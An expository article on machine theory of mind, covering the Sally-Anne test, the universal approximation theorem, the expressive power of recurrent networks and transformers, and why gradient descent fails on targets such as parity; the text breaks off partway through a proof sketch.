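# Can neural networks learn to model other minds? What they can represent and what training produces

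## What would it mean for a neural network to model another mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to an agent and use them to predict what it will do. People rely on it all day, for instance to guess whether the driver at a junction has seen them. It would be useful in machines too. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, list dialogue systems that must work out what a user intends, tutoring programs that must track a student's misconceptions, and vehicles that share the road with others.

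Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, and predicting what someone will do next seems to be such a function. But training may produce a network quite different from the one that could make these predictions, and most of the disagreement about machine theory of mind is about that difference.

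### How a neural network computes and learns

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic part is the unit, or "neuron", a name that comes from a loose likeness to cells in the brain. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give as the most popular choice max(z, 0), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. A unit with two inputs then computes

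y = max(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, 0).

If the weights are 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give an output of 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give a weighted sum of −2, so the output is 0.

A neural network's units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, which sets its weights, and engineers don't program them in.

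Training needs a number that measures how well the network is doing, the training objective. For a network that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets, the objective is an error: the distance between the scores that the network gives each category and the scores it should have given. The learning algorithm works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount. The list of all these amounts is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

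new weight = old weight − η × ∂E/∂w,

where E is the error and η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure, does this for a handful of examples at a time and repeats it over many handfuls until the average error stops falling. LeCun and colleagues compare the process to a descent through a hilly landscape in which every position is one setting of the weights. Where a network controls an agent, such as a game player, the objective is often a reward, and training moves the weights towards behaviour that earns more of it.

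The objective, E, is the only part of the update formula that reflects what the designer wanted. A designer may hope that a network will come to understand people, but that hope doesn't affect the weights unless understanding people changes E.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne test

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called this a theory because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to predict behaviour.

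Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the cage or lay behind a box. The trainer paused each tape in its last seconds, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, in which a box was weighed down with cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff interpreted this to mean that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They admitted that she might instead have been completing a sequence of events familiar from her own life, or choosing what she herself would have done in the actor's place. They had some evidence against the second explanation. In a further test, she picked good outcomes for her favourite trainer eight times out of eight, but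 for a man she did not care for only twice out of eight, although her liking for particular photographs explained part of the difference.

Whether apes have a theory of mind proved hard to settle. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, saw no substantial progress after twenty years of research. Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence at that time that they understand false beliefs. Chimpanzees later passed a false-belief test based on eye movements, and researchers immediately disputed what the result meant.

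False beliefs matter so much here because predictions based on what a person believes differ from predictions based on the facts only when the belief is false. If Sally correctly believes that her marble is in the basket, an observer can predict where she will look from the marble's position alone, without considering what she believes. The psychologists Wimmer and Perner devised a puppet play on this principle in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used it to compare autistic children with two other groups. The version now known as the Sally-Anne test runs as follows.

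1. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves.
2. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in a box.
3. Sally comes back and wants her marble.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) points out that reaching it takes two mental states, Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. The child needs the desire to explain why Sally would look at all, and the belief to predict which container she will try. Leslie (1994) reports that children pass the test by about age four, though a review, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, dates a stable grasp of false belief to five or six.

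A child might also fail just because the story is hard to follow. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first position, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Like Sally's belief, the photograph is out of date, but a photograph has no mind. Comparing the two tasks separates difficulty with beliefs from difficulty with outdated records in general.

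### Reacting, predicting and inferring

"Modelling another mind" can mean at least four different abilities, and people often switch from one to another when making claims about machines. Suppose Anne wants to keep the marble.

*Reacting* means that Anne's behaviour depends on Sally's, as when Anne steps away from the box whenever Sally comes through the door. Anne can do this out of fixed habit, without expecting Sally to do anything in particular next.

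*Predicting* means that Anne expects Sally to do something in particular next. Anne may have noticed that Sally always returns to the last place she put something, and so expect her to go to the basket.

*Inferring* means that Anne attributes to Sally the mental states behind her action: Sally wants the marble and thinks it is in the basket. In familiar cases this gives the same prediction as the regularity alone, but it also helps in new cases. If Anne hears a friend tell Sally that the marble is in the box, she can revise the belief she attributes to Sally and expect her to look there, which she could not have predicted from the regularity.

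Finally, Anne can infer what Sally believes about the beliefs of others. Suppose that Sally watched the theft through the keyhole and Anne did not notice. Sally then knows where the marble is, and she knows that Anne thinks she doesn't. A belief about the world, such as "the marble is in the basket", is a first-order belief, and attributing one to somebody is first-order theory of mind. A belief about someone's belief is second-order, and further levels are possible. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four levels make people uncomfortable.

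In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) describe a scale of depth of mentalizing. At depth −1 an agent considers only its own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. At depth 0 it also considers its partner's policy, and at depth 1 it considers what the partner believes about the agent's own policy. The scale separates reacting from the rest and first-order from higher-order belief, but it does not separate predicting from inferring, because an agent at depth 0 might represent its partner's policy as a bare regularity or as the product of wants and beliefs. Greater depth is not always better. Wagner and colleagues note that deeper mentalizing takes time and energy, and that animals and people who cooperate can often manage with very little of it because they share norms for how to act.

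Researchers also disagree about how much a theory of mind has to do. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that the field has lacked a rigorous definition of its subject, and he wants a machine to explain why people act as they do as well as predict their actions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) argue that people understand one another without knowing what each other's neurons are doing, so a model of an agent should count as good if it helps with tasks such as prediction and planning, even if it barely resembles the agent's actual workings. By that standard, a network could have a good model of a person without being able to explain why the person acts as they do.

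### Prediction as a function

Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to define exactly. Albrecht and Stone write H = ⟨o¹, o², …, oᵗ⟩ for the history of everything observed so far, and P(aⱼ | H) for the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ after that history. A predictor is then a function that takes H and returns a probability for each action available to the agent, with the probabilities adding up to 1. If the agent never acts at random, one action has probability 1 and all the others have 0. If the agent responds only to the latest observation, the predictor can ignore the rest of H.

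The function for the Sally-Anne story is small enough to show in full. The probabilities below are invented for illustration and include a small chance that Sally makes a mistake.

| History, after Sally puts the marble in the basket | Looks in basket | Looks in box |
|---|---|---|
| Sally leaves, Anne moves the marble to the box, Sally returns | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble to the box | 0.05 | 0.95 |
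| Sally leaves, Anne touches nothing, Sally returns | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sally leaves, Anne moves the marble to the box, a friend tells Sally, Sally returns | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The table has one column for what happened and two for what Sally will do. It has no column for what Sally believes, but it is still a well-defined function. A machine could get all four rows right by storing them.

A machine could also produce the same numbers by keeping a running record of where the marble is *as far as Sally has been able to find out*. It would update the record when she sees or hears something, and predict that she will look in the recorded place. That record functions as a belief, whatever a programmer calls it. Nobody could tell the two machines apart by their answers on these four histories. But they work differently inside, and their answers would differ on a fifth history, because the stored table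 has no row for it.

So a claim about prediction concerns a system's inputs and outputs, whereas a claim about modelling concerns what happens between them. Albrecht and Stone use "model" broadly, for any function from observed history to a prediction about an agent, and in that sense the stored table is a model of Sally. A narrower term, *agent model*, is more useful for networks. It means an internal state that carries information about another agent's hidden traits and that the system uses. If numbers inside a network vary with what Sally knows but have no effect on its output, the network has no agent model of her.

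An *opponent model* is an agent model of an adversary in a game. Much of the literature uses "opponent modelling" for modelling any agent, a usage that Albrecht and Stone trace to early work on competitive games such as chess. A *self-model* is an internal state that the system uses and that carries information about the system's own traits, abilities or future behaviour. Premack and Woodruff's original definition of theory of mind allowed for self-models, since it included mental states imputed "to himself" as well as to others.

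### The argument in six steps

With these terms in place, the case against reading too much into the power of neural networks is short.

1. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function.
2. Predicting an agent from its history is a function.
3. So some network predicts the agent.
4. Training selects only what improves its objective.
5. An autopilot or a board-game player can do well on its objective without modelling minds.
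6. So the capacity to represent such a model does not by itself yield one.

Step 1, that networks can approximate any continuous function, is a theorem with conditions on the range of inputs and the size of the network. Step 2, that prediction is a function, is close to a definition, but applying the theorem to it requires writing histories as lists of numbers and assuming that the resulting function is continuous or nearly so. Step 3, that a predicting network exists, then follows by logic, but it does not guarantee useful predictions. If Sally decides by tossing a coin, the best possible predictor gives each container a probability of one half, and a network that matches it is of little use. Albrecht and Stone warn of a related problem, that predictions can be very unreliable when the history does not reveal the factors on which an agent bases its decisions. The existence of a network that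 predicts Sally also does not establish that it contains an agent model of her, as the stored table shows.

The claim about training (step 4) is partly mathematical and partly empirical. The mathematical part is that gradient descent moves the weights by a formula in which only the objective appears. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that, as a result, if an agent that learns from reward can get the reward without any skill resembling theory of mind, it can learn to do so. But many settings of the weights may score equally well, and experiments are needed to find out which of them a given network will reach and what else that network will contain as a by-product.

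An autopilot can hold a plane at a set altitude without modelling another agent. It compares the measured altitude with the target and corrects the difference. Board games involve an opponent, but the classical method for chess, known as minimax, does not model that opponent's particular beliefs or habits. It assumes that every opponent will make the strongest possible reply, and picks the move that leaves the player best off against that reply. Albrecht and Stone cite work from the 1980s and 1990s which recognised that real players have weaknesses, and that a program with information about those weaknesses could do better than minimax. Whether a board-game program can benefit from modelling its opponent therefore depends on who the opponent is and how the program's objective defines success.

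If the earlier steps hold, it follows only that capacity is not sufficient for a network to form an agent model (step 6). This is compatible with no trained network ever having formed one, and also with most of them forming one because their objectives happen to reward it. Aru and colleagues doubt that any simple reward would necessarily lead to theory of mind. Rabinowitz and colleagues hold that many of the early difficulties become simple learning problems once they are formulated in the right way.

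## Can a neural network represent a model of another agent?

The first three steps of the argument concern a network's representational capacity, which is the set of functions it can compute or approximate under some setting of its weights. They do not cover how to find those weights. Their main support is the universal approximation theorem, which several researchers proved independently in the late 1980s.

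### The universal approximation theorem

The theorem applies to networks with a single layer of units between input and output, known as a hidden layer. The input x is a list of n numbers. Each hidden unit adds a constant θ to its weighted sum of the inputs before applying its non-linear function σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + α₂σ(w₂·x + θ₂) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + θ_N),

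where N is the number of hidden units and wⱼ·x is the weighted sum that unit j forms.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took σ to be any continuous function that approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative ones. He let each input range from 0 to 1. For every continuous function f on that domain and every error ε > 0, he proved, there is a network G with

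|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the domain.

The error is therefore small everywhere, not just on average. In the same year, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved the result for any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof allows any activation function that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, even if it has sudden jumps. A family of networks that can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired is called a universal approximator.

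Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, leaving aside some very irregular functions, an activation function works if and only if it is not a polynomial. For example, σ(z) = z² fails because every hidden unit computes a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the inputs, and so does any sum of hidden units, however many there are. The popular choice max(z, 0) works because it has a kink at zero and so is not a polynomial. The constants θ matter too. With σ = sin and no constants, every network with one input computes a function for which G(−x) = −G(x), and no such function comes close to the cosine.

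Each condition of the theorem has a counterpart in the prediction of agents.

| Condition | What it requires when the target is a prediction about an agent |
|---|---|
| Continuous target | A tiny change in the history changes the predicted probabilities only slightly |
| Bounded domain | Distances, speeds and other inputs stay within fixed limits |
| Fixed number of inputs | No history is longer than some maximum |
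| Non-polynomial activation | Nothing about the agent; standard networks satisfy it |
| No limit on the number of units or the size of the weights | Somebody can afford the network |

A network can meet the continuity requirement and still approximate an agent that switches abruptly from one action to another, as people often do. A driver might brake whenever the gap ahead is 30 metres or less and never otherwise, so the right prediction jumps from 1 to 0 at 30 metres. A continuous network cannot match the jump exactly, but Cybenko showed that it can confine its errors to an arbitrarily narrow band beside the boundary. If there are only finitely many possible histories, continuity is no obstacle, because Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with n hidden units can take any values at n chosen points. The stored table for the Sally-Anne story has four rows, so four hidden units are enough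 to reproduce it.

### How many units it takes

Cybenko's proof contains no recipe for building the network. It assumes that some continuous function lies out of reach and derives a contradiction. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, a set of lecture notes, gives a simple construction for a network with one input between 0 and 1. The target g must be M-Lipschitz, which means that its graph is nowhere steeper than M:

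|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ M|x − x′|.

Each hidden unit is a switch that outputs 1 if its input reaches the unit's threshold and 0 otherwise.

1. Take N = M/ε hidden units, rounded up, and space their thresholds ε/M apart: b₀ = 0, b₁ = ε/M, b₂ = 2ε/M and so on.
2. Give the first unit the output weight g(0), and every later unit the weight g(bᵢ) − g(bᵢ₋₁), which is the amount by which the target has changed since the previous threshold.
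3. For an input x, the units whose thresholds lie at or below x are on. Their weights add up to g(bₖ), where bₖ is the last threshold that x has reached.

The network's output is a step function that equals the target at every threshold. Since x lies within ε/M of bₖ, the target's values at x and bₖ differ by at most M × ε/M = ε, so the network's error at x is at most ε.

Suppose g gives the probability that a pedestrian will step into the road as a function of the distance to the next car, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose M = 2. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 takes only 20 units, and keeping it to at most 0.01 takes only 200.

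With more inputs, the steps of the staircase become boxes. If the boxes must have sides of length δ to keep the error small, a domain with d inputs contains about 1/δᵈ of them, and the number of units grows at least as fast. For δ = 0.1, two inputs give 100 boxes and ten inputs give ten billion. Sutherland notes that no construction can avoid this exponential growth if the network has to be able to approximate an arbitrary continuous function. Cybenko suspected in 1989 that the great majority of approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

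Particular functions can need far fewer units than arbitrary ones. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered targets that do not oscillate too much, in a sense defined through their Fourier transforms. For these, the squared error of a network with n units falls in proportion to 1/n, whatever the number of inputs. But the constant of proportionality measures how much the target oscillates, and it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as the essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out. The essay puts more weight on the fact that many functions of practical interest break down into small steps, as adding a long list of numbers breaks down into adding two numbers at a time. A network with many layers can perform such steps one after another, and for some families of functions it then needs exponentially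 fewer units than a network with one hidden layer.

### Two networks that make the same predictions

How hard it is to predict an agent depends on the kind of function the network has to compute. A small game shows how much the difficulty can vary. Two players each choose between two actions, coded 0 and 1, in each of fifty rounds, and a network has to predict the last move of one of them, the partner. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁴⁹ possible histories of the first 49 rounds, or about 3.2 × 10²⁹.

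Suppose that a partner is equally likely to be a copier or a contrarian. A copier repeats the other player's previous move with probability 0.9, and a contrarian does the opposite with probability 0.9. The partner's agent type (copier or contrarian) is hidden from the predictor, which receives only the moves.

One way to predict the partner is to use a table with a row for every history. A network with one hidden unit per row can reproduce the table exactly, by the theorem of Hornik and colleagues. A machine that evaluated a billion units per second would take about ten trillion years to make one prediction with the network.

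The other way is to keep a running score c. It starts at 0, goes up by 1 whenever the partner copies and goes down by 1 whenever the partner does not. Every copied move makes it 0.9/0.1 = 9 times more likely, relative to the alternative, that the partner is a copier, and every uncopied move makes it 9 times less likely. The odds that the partner is a copier are therefore 9ᶜ to 1, and

P(partner copies next) = (0.9 × 9ᶜ + 0.1) / (9ᶜ + 1).

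If c = 0, the probability is 0.5. If c = 2, it is already 0.89.

A network with 195 units can do this calculation. The partner has had 48 chances to copy. For each chance, let y be the partner's move and x the other player's move in the round before. Two units, max(x − y, 0) and max(y − x, 0), add up to 1 if the moves differ and 0 if they match, so 96 units are enough to compute the score. One more unit passes on the other player's latest move, which the partner is about to copy or defy. The score can take 49 values and that move can take two, which makes 98 cases, and a second hidden layer of 98 units can give each case its correct probability.

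Like the two machines that predicted Sally, these networks give the same answer for every possible history but work differently inside. The small network has an agent model because it bases its prediction on c, which reflects the partner's hidden type, while the large network has only rows and no agent model. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with these outputs exists, but either of these networks would fit that guarantee.

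The two networks can differ on inputs outside the list of histories. If an observer misses one of the partner's moves and enters 0.5 for it, the missing move adds nothing to c in the small network, which is the desired result. The large network's output depends on how its units fill the gaps between rows. The theorem covers only the domain on which the target is specified, and outside it the approximation can be very poor. For every input above 1, for example, the output of Sutherland's staircase network stays where it was at the last threshold, whatever the target does there.

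The copier and the contrarian take little computation to predict because their own rules are simple. Sutherland mentions a general result of this kind. If a program computes a function from strings of 0s and 1s to 0 or 1 in at most T steps, some network of size at most proportional to T² computes the same function. Predicting a partner that always decides within 1,000 steps, without randomness, would therefore need at most about a million units, up to a constant factor, provided that the network receives everything on which the partner bases its decision. This is a much better reason than the universal approximation theorem for thinking that useful predictors of agents exist, because it ties the size of the predictor to how much computation the agent uses to decide.

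For people, nobody knows what T is. Sutherland's example is a network that approximates the next bit of a very smart human's response to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Such a network exists and is very large. A very large decision tree, a program that runs a fixed series of yes-or-no tests, could do the same.

### Histories of any length

The small network has 98 inputs, two for each of 49 completed rounds. It has no input for the outcome of round 50, so it cannot predict round 51. Interactions with other agents rarely have a maximum length, so a network that is to keep predicting another agent indefinitely needs some form of memory.

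A recurrent network has one. Its units feed back into themselves, so that their values after one observation help to determine their values after the next:

s(t + 1) = σ(A s(t) + b u(t) + θ).

Here s(t) is the list of the units' values at time t, u(t) is the new observation, and A, b and θ are weights and constants that stay the same at every step. The running score fits this format because the new score depends only on the old score and the latest moves.

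How much a recurrent network can store depends on the values its units can take. If each of N units is either 0 or 1, the network has at most 2ᴺ states. It is then a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Three binary values are enough for the Sally-Anne story, because a record of where the marble is, where Sally last knew it to be and whether she is in the room has eight possible states. But in a game with no last round, c can grow without limit, and no finite automaton can hold it exactly. This hardly matters in this game, because once c reaches 10, the prediction is within a billionth of 0.9 and the network could stop counting.

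Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, removed the limit by letting each unit take any rational value between 0 and 1. They proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of such units can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, so the result covers every possible program.

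Siegelmann and Sontag's proof stores a number of any size in a single unit. The count s becomes a binary fraction with s ones after the point, so 2 is 0.11, or 3/4. To add one, the network replaces the unit's value q with q/2 + 1/2, which turns 3/4 into 7/8, or 0.111. To subtract one, it replaces q with 2q − 1. To check whether the count is zero, it doubles q and cuts off anything above 1, which gives 0 for a count of zero and 1 for any other count. Three such counters and a finite automaton to control them can simulate any Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag first estimated that fewer than 100,000 units would be enough for a network that can run every program. They reduced this to about 1,000 in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) and to 886 in a later proof.

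All of this depends on unlimited precision. A count of s takes s binary digits, and the 64-bit format in which computers commonly store such values holds 53. At a count of 54, the value rounds up to exactly 1. Subtracting one then gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the counter can never return to zero. On real hardware, every recurrent network is a finite automaton, although usually one with an enormous number of states. Siegelmann and Sontag said that they were ignoring practicality and training. Their theorem shows that the design of recurrent networks does not in itself rule out following a complicated agent for an unlimited time, but it does not show what a network of a given size and precision can do.

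### Transformers, with and without intermediate steps

Most large language models are transformers, which handle history differently. A transformer's input is a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, every position takes in information from earlier positions through a weighted average, called attention, and ordinary units then process the result. The whole history remains available, so the network doesn't need to compress it into a state. The number of layers is fixed, though, so a longer history gives the transformer more to process in parallel but no more steps in sequence.

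This restricts what a transformer can compute if it has to answer at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) summarize the results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They assume that for an input of n tokens, the transformer stores each number using digits proportional to log n, just enough to represent positions and sums. Whatever its weights, it can then solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits with a constant number of layers and a moderate number of parts can solve. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ does not include the simulation of every finite automaton.

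A transformer can easily handle the ordinary Sally-Anne story. It has to find the last event Sally saw and read off where the marble was, and attention is well suited to such lookups. A shell game is harder. Suppose the marble is under one of five cups, and Sally watches somebody swap the cups many times but leaves the room before the last few swaps. To know where she thinks the marble is, an observer must follow it through every swap she saw. This kind of tracking is as hard as simulating any finite automaton. If the common belief about TC⁰ is right, no single transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can do it perfectly for games of every length. Some transformer can do it for games of up to fifty swaps, because the number of possible games is finite.

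The limit is less strict when the transformer produces intermediate tokens before its answer, a practice known as chain of thought. It can write the marble's position after the first swap as a token, use that token to work out the position after the second, and so on. The tokens then serve the same function as a recurrent network's state. Merrill and Sabharwal show how much this adds to what a transformer can compute.

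| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every finite automaton, among other things |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of n |

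The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help, and they expect the last row to be impractical for large transformers.

Precision matters less for transformers that use chain of thought than for Siegelmann and Sontag's counters. According to the survey in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers and finite precision solve inherently sequential problems.

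Adding layers is another way around this limit. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 swaps take only ten rounds. The number of layers would need to grow only with the logarithm of the history's length. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed transformers of this kind in a later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

### What "in principle" is worth

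Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that a network can fail in an application for only three reasons: inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. Anyone who doubts that a network could predict a given agent therefore has to point to one of these reasons, rather than claim that networks in general are the wrong kind of thing to predict minds. The third reason covers agents that toss coins or act on private information, but the theorem still applies to the probabilities of their actions.

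This reasoning is not specific to neural networks. As *Approximation is expensive* points out, polynomials and lookup tables are also universal approximators, and few people would take that as a sign that a lookup table understands anyone. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument therefore hold under the stated conditions, but only for input-output behaviour.

A network's size is the best evidence these results offer about how it works internally. A network with 195 units cannot store a table of 3.2 × 10²⁹ unrelated rows, so if it predicts well across all possible histories, it must use some regularity in the partner's behaviour. But that regularity might not be the partner's hidden type. A network also rarely faces all possible histories. If it has trained on a million games and later meets only similar ones, a table with a million rows might predict well enough, and many networks are large enough to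 hold one.

All of these results also assume that the network already has the right weights. In his slides for a talk at DeepMind, *Universality of Neural Networks*, Hutter describes representation as necessary but not sufficient for learnability, which is whether a training procedure can find those weights with a feasible amount of data and computation.

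## Can training find every function that a network can represent?

*Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow* (Yarotsky, 2024) shows that gradient descent can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. If a model has fewer parameters than the number of values needed to describe the target, then every target has others arbitrarily close to it that gradient descent cannot learn. Yet some specially designed models with only two parameters can learn all but a tiny share of targets.

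### A ladder from existence to learning

In *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), an entry in his online notebooks, the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists the claims that people often confuse with one another. The table below gives his list, from the least demanding claim to the most. "Loss" is the error that training is meant to reduce, and "expected loss" is its average over all possible cases, weighted by how often each occurs.

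| Rung | Claim about the target function |
|---|---|
| Realisation | Some setting of the weights computes it exactly |
| Approximation | Some settings come as close to it as wished |
| Unique minimum | It alone has the lowest expected loss |
| Minimum in the limit | No network reaches the lowest expected loss, but networks that approach it also approach the target |
| Consistency | As the data grow, the functions with the lowest loss on those data converge on the target |
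| Some algorithm | Some algorithm, however slow, delivers functions that converge on the target |
| Tractable algorithm | A reasonably fast algorithm does so |
| Gradient descent | The usual training procedure does so |

The universal approximation theorem establishes the approximation rung. It also helps with the minimum in the limit, but only in combination with a suitable loss. Suppose a network predicts with probability q that the copier will copy, when the true probability is 0.9. With squared error, the expected loss is

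0.9(1 − q)² + 0.1q² = (q − 0.9)² + 0.09,

which is lowest at q = 0.9 and nowhere else. With absolute error it is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q, which is lowest at q = 1. A network that minimised absolute error perfectly would treat the copier as certain to copy. Even a good loss leaves some predictions open, because histories that never occur add nothing to the expected loss.

Training may not find the right function because finite data can leave many functions that fit equally well. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 128 possible cases. If a network trains on 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, fit the training data perfectly and differ only on the other 64 cases. More data leave fewer such functions, and Abbe and Sandon (2020) note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that the amount needed grows only moderately with the size of the network. Finding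 the weights with the lowest training error is also NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can do it in every case. Gradient descent often succeeds anyway, but it fails on some simple functions.

### Why parity defeats gradient descent

A parity function takes d inputs, each 0 or 1, and depends only on a hidden subset of them. It outputs +1 if that subset contains an even number of 1s and −1 if it contains an odd number. A partner in a game could follow such a rule by checking a secret selection of the other player's last thirty moves and playing 1 whenever that selection contains an odd number of 1s.

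In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of d input bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d units, which is enough to represent every parity on d inputs. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

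The reason lies in the gradient. Let the error on one example be ½(G − h)², where G is the network's output and h the target. For any weight w, let g be the rate at which the output changes as w grows. Averaged over all inputs,

∂E/∂w = mean of (G × g) − mean of (h × g).

Only the last term involves the target, so gradient descent can learn about the hidden subset only through the correlation between h and g.

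With d = 2, there are four inputs and four subsets. A hidden unit max(x₁ + x₂, 0) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. For the weight that connects this unit to the network's output, g is the unit's output.

| Hidden subset | h on 00 | h on 01 | h on 10 | h on 11 | Mean of h × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| x₁ only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −½ |
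| x₂ only | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −½ |
| Both inputs | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The squares of the last column add up to the mean of g², which is (0 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5. Any two of the targets agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they behave like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations must then add up to the squared length of g, which is the mean of g², so a weight can correlate strongly with one parity only by correlating less with the others.

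For d inputs, 2ᵈ parities share this fixed total. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance across parities is therefore at most M/2ᵈ, where M bounds the mean squared size of g over all the weights together. With thirty inputs there are about a billion parities, and the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is typically about 33,000 times smaller than g. With a hundred inputs it is about 10¹⁵ times smaller, so the gradient is practically the same whichever subset is correct. Adding layers or units does not help, because the bound holds for every architecture.

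A tractable algorithm can learn parity from data without errors, although ordinary gradient descent fails to. Each example gives one linear equation about the hidden subset, and a few more than thirty examples are usually enough to solve for the subset by school algebra with even and odd numbers.

The difficulty also depends on how many subsets are possible. There are only 435 ways to choose two of thirty inputs, but about 155 million ways to choose fifteen. Abbe and Sandon show that gradient descent, with a little noise and a moderate number of steps, can learn random parities on k inputs only if k stays fixed as the total number of inputs grows.

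The game with the copier and the contrarian is a mild case of the same problem. If the other player moves at random, no single earlier move or pair of moves helps to predict the partner's next move. A network has to combine three moves: the one the partner is about to copy or defy, an earlier move by the other player, and the partner's response to that earlier move. Together these predict the next move correctly 82 per cent of the time. Of the 152,096 ways to choose three of the network's 98 inputs, 48 work. These combinations give gradient descent a much stronger signal than a parity on fifteen inputs does, and the prediction improves gradually as the network uses more of them.

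Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested whether labels for the intermediate steps help. They showed a network k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. The network learned quickly when they trained it on the slope of each line as well as the final answer. With only the final answer, it learned much more slowly, and for larger k it made no progress even in eight times as many steps. A network that learns from people's actions usually lacks intermediate labels too, because it receives the action that a belief led to but no label for the belief.

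Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent, using one example at a time, can train a neural network to learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. Their proof uses specially built starting weights that make the network imitate the other algorithm as it trains. They see no obvious practical reason to train a network this way, but their theorem shows that the claim that neural networks "cannot learn parity" is too broad. Any proof that training fails must make assumptions about the starting weights or the number of examples per step.

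### When only a deep network will do

Parity is hard to learn because there are so many candidate functions, but training can also fail on a single known function if it varies too rapidly. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one input between 0 and 1. The target function divides this interval into 2ⁿ equal stripes and alternates between +1 and −1 from one stripe to the next. A network with n layers needs only a few units per layer to compute it, because each layer can fold the interval in half like a strip of paper, doubling the number of stripes. With n = 20, there are about a million stripes. A much shallower network of moderate size can do barely better than guessing.

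According to Malach and colleagues, gradient descent cannot learn such a target even in the deep network that represents it. They prove more generally that if gradient descent makes real progress on a target, some three-layer network can approximate it at least weakly, meaning slightly better than a predictor that always outputs zero. The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Near ordinary starting weights, the effect of each weight on the output varies smoothly with the input.
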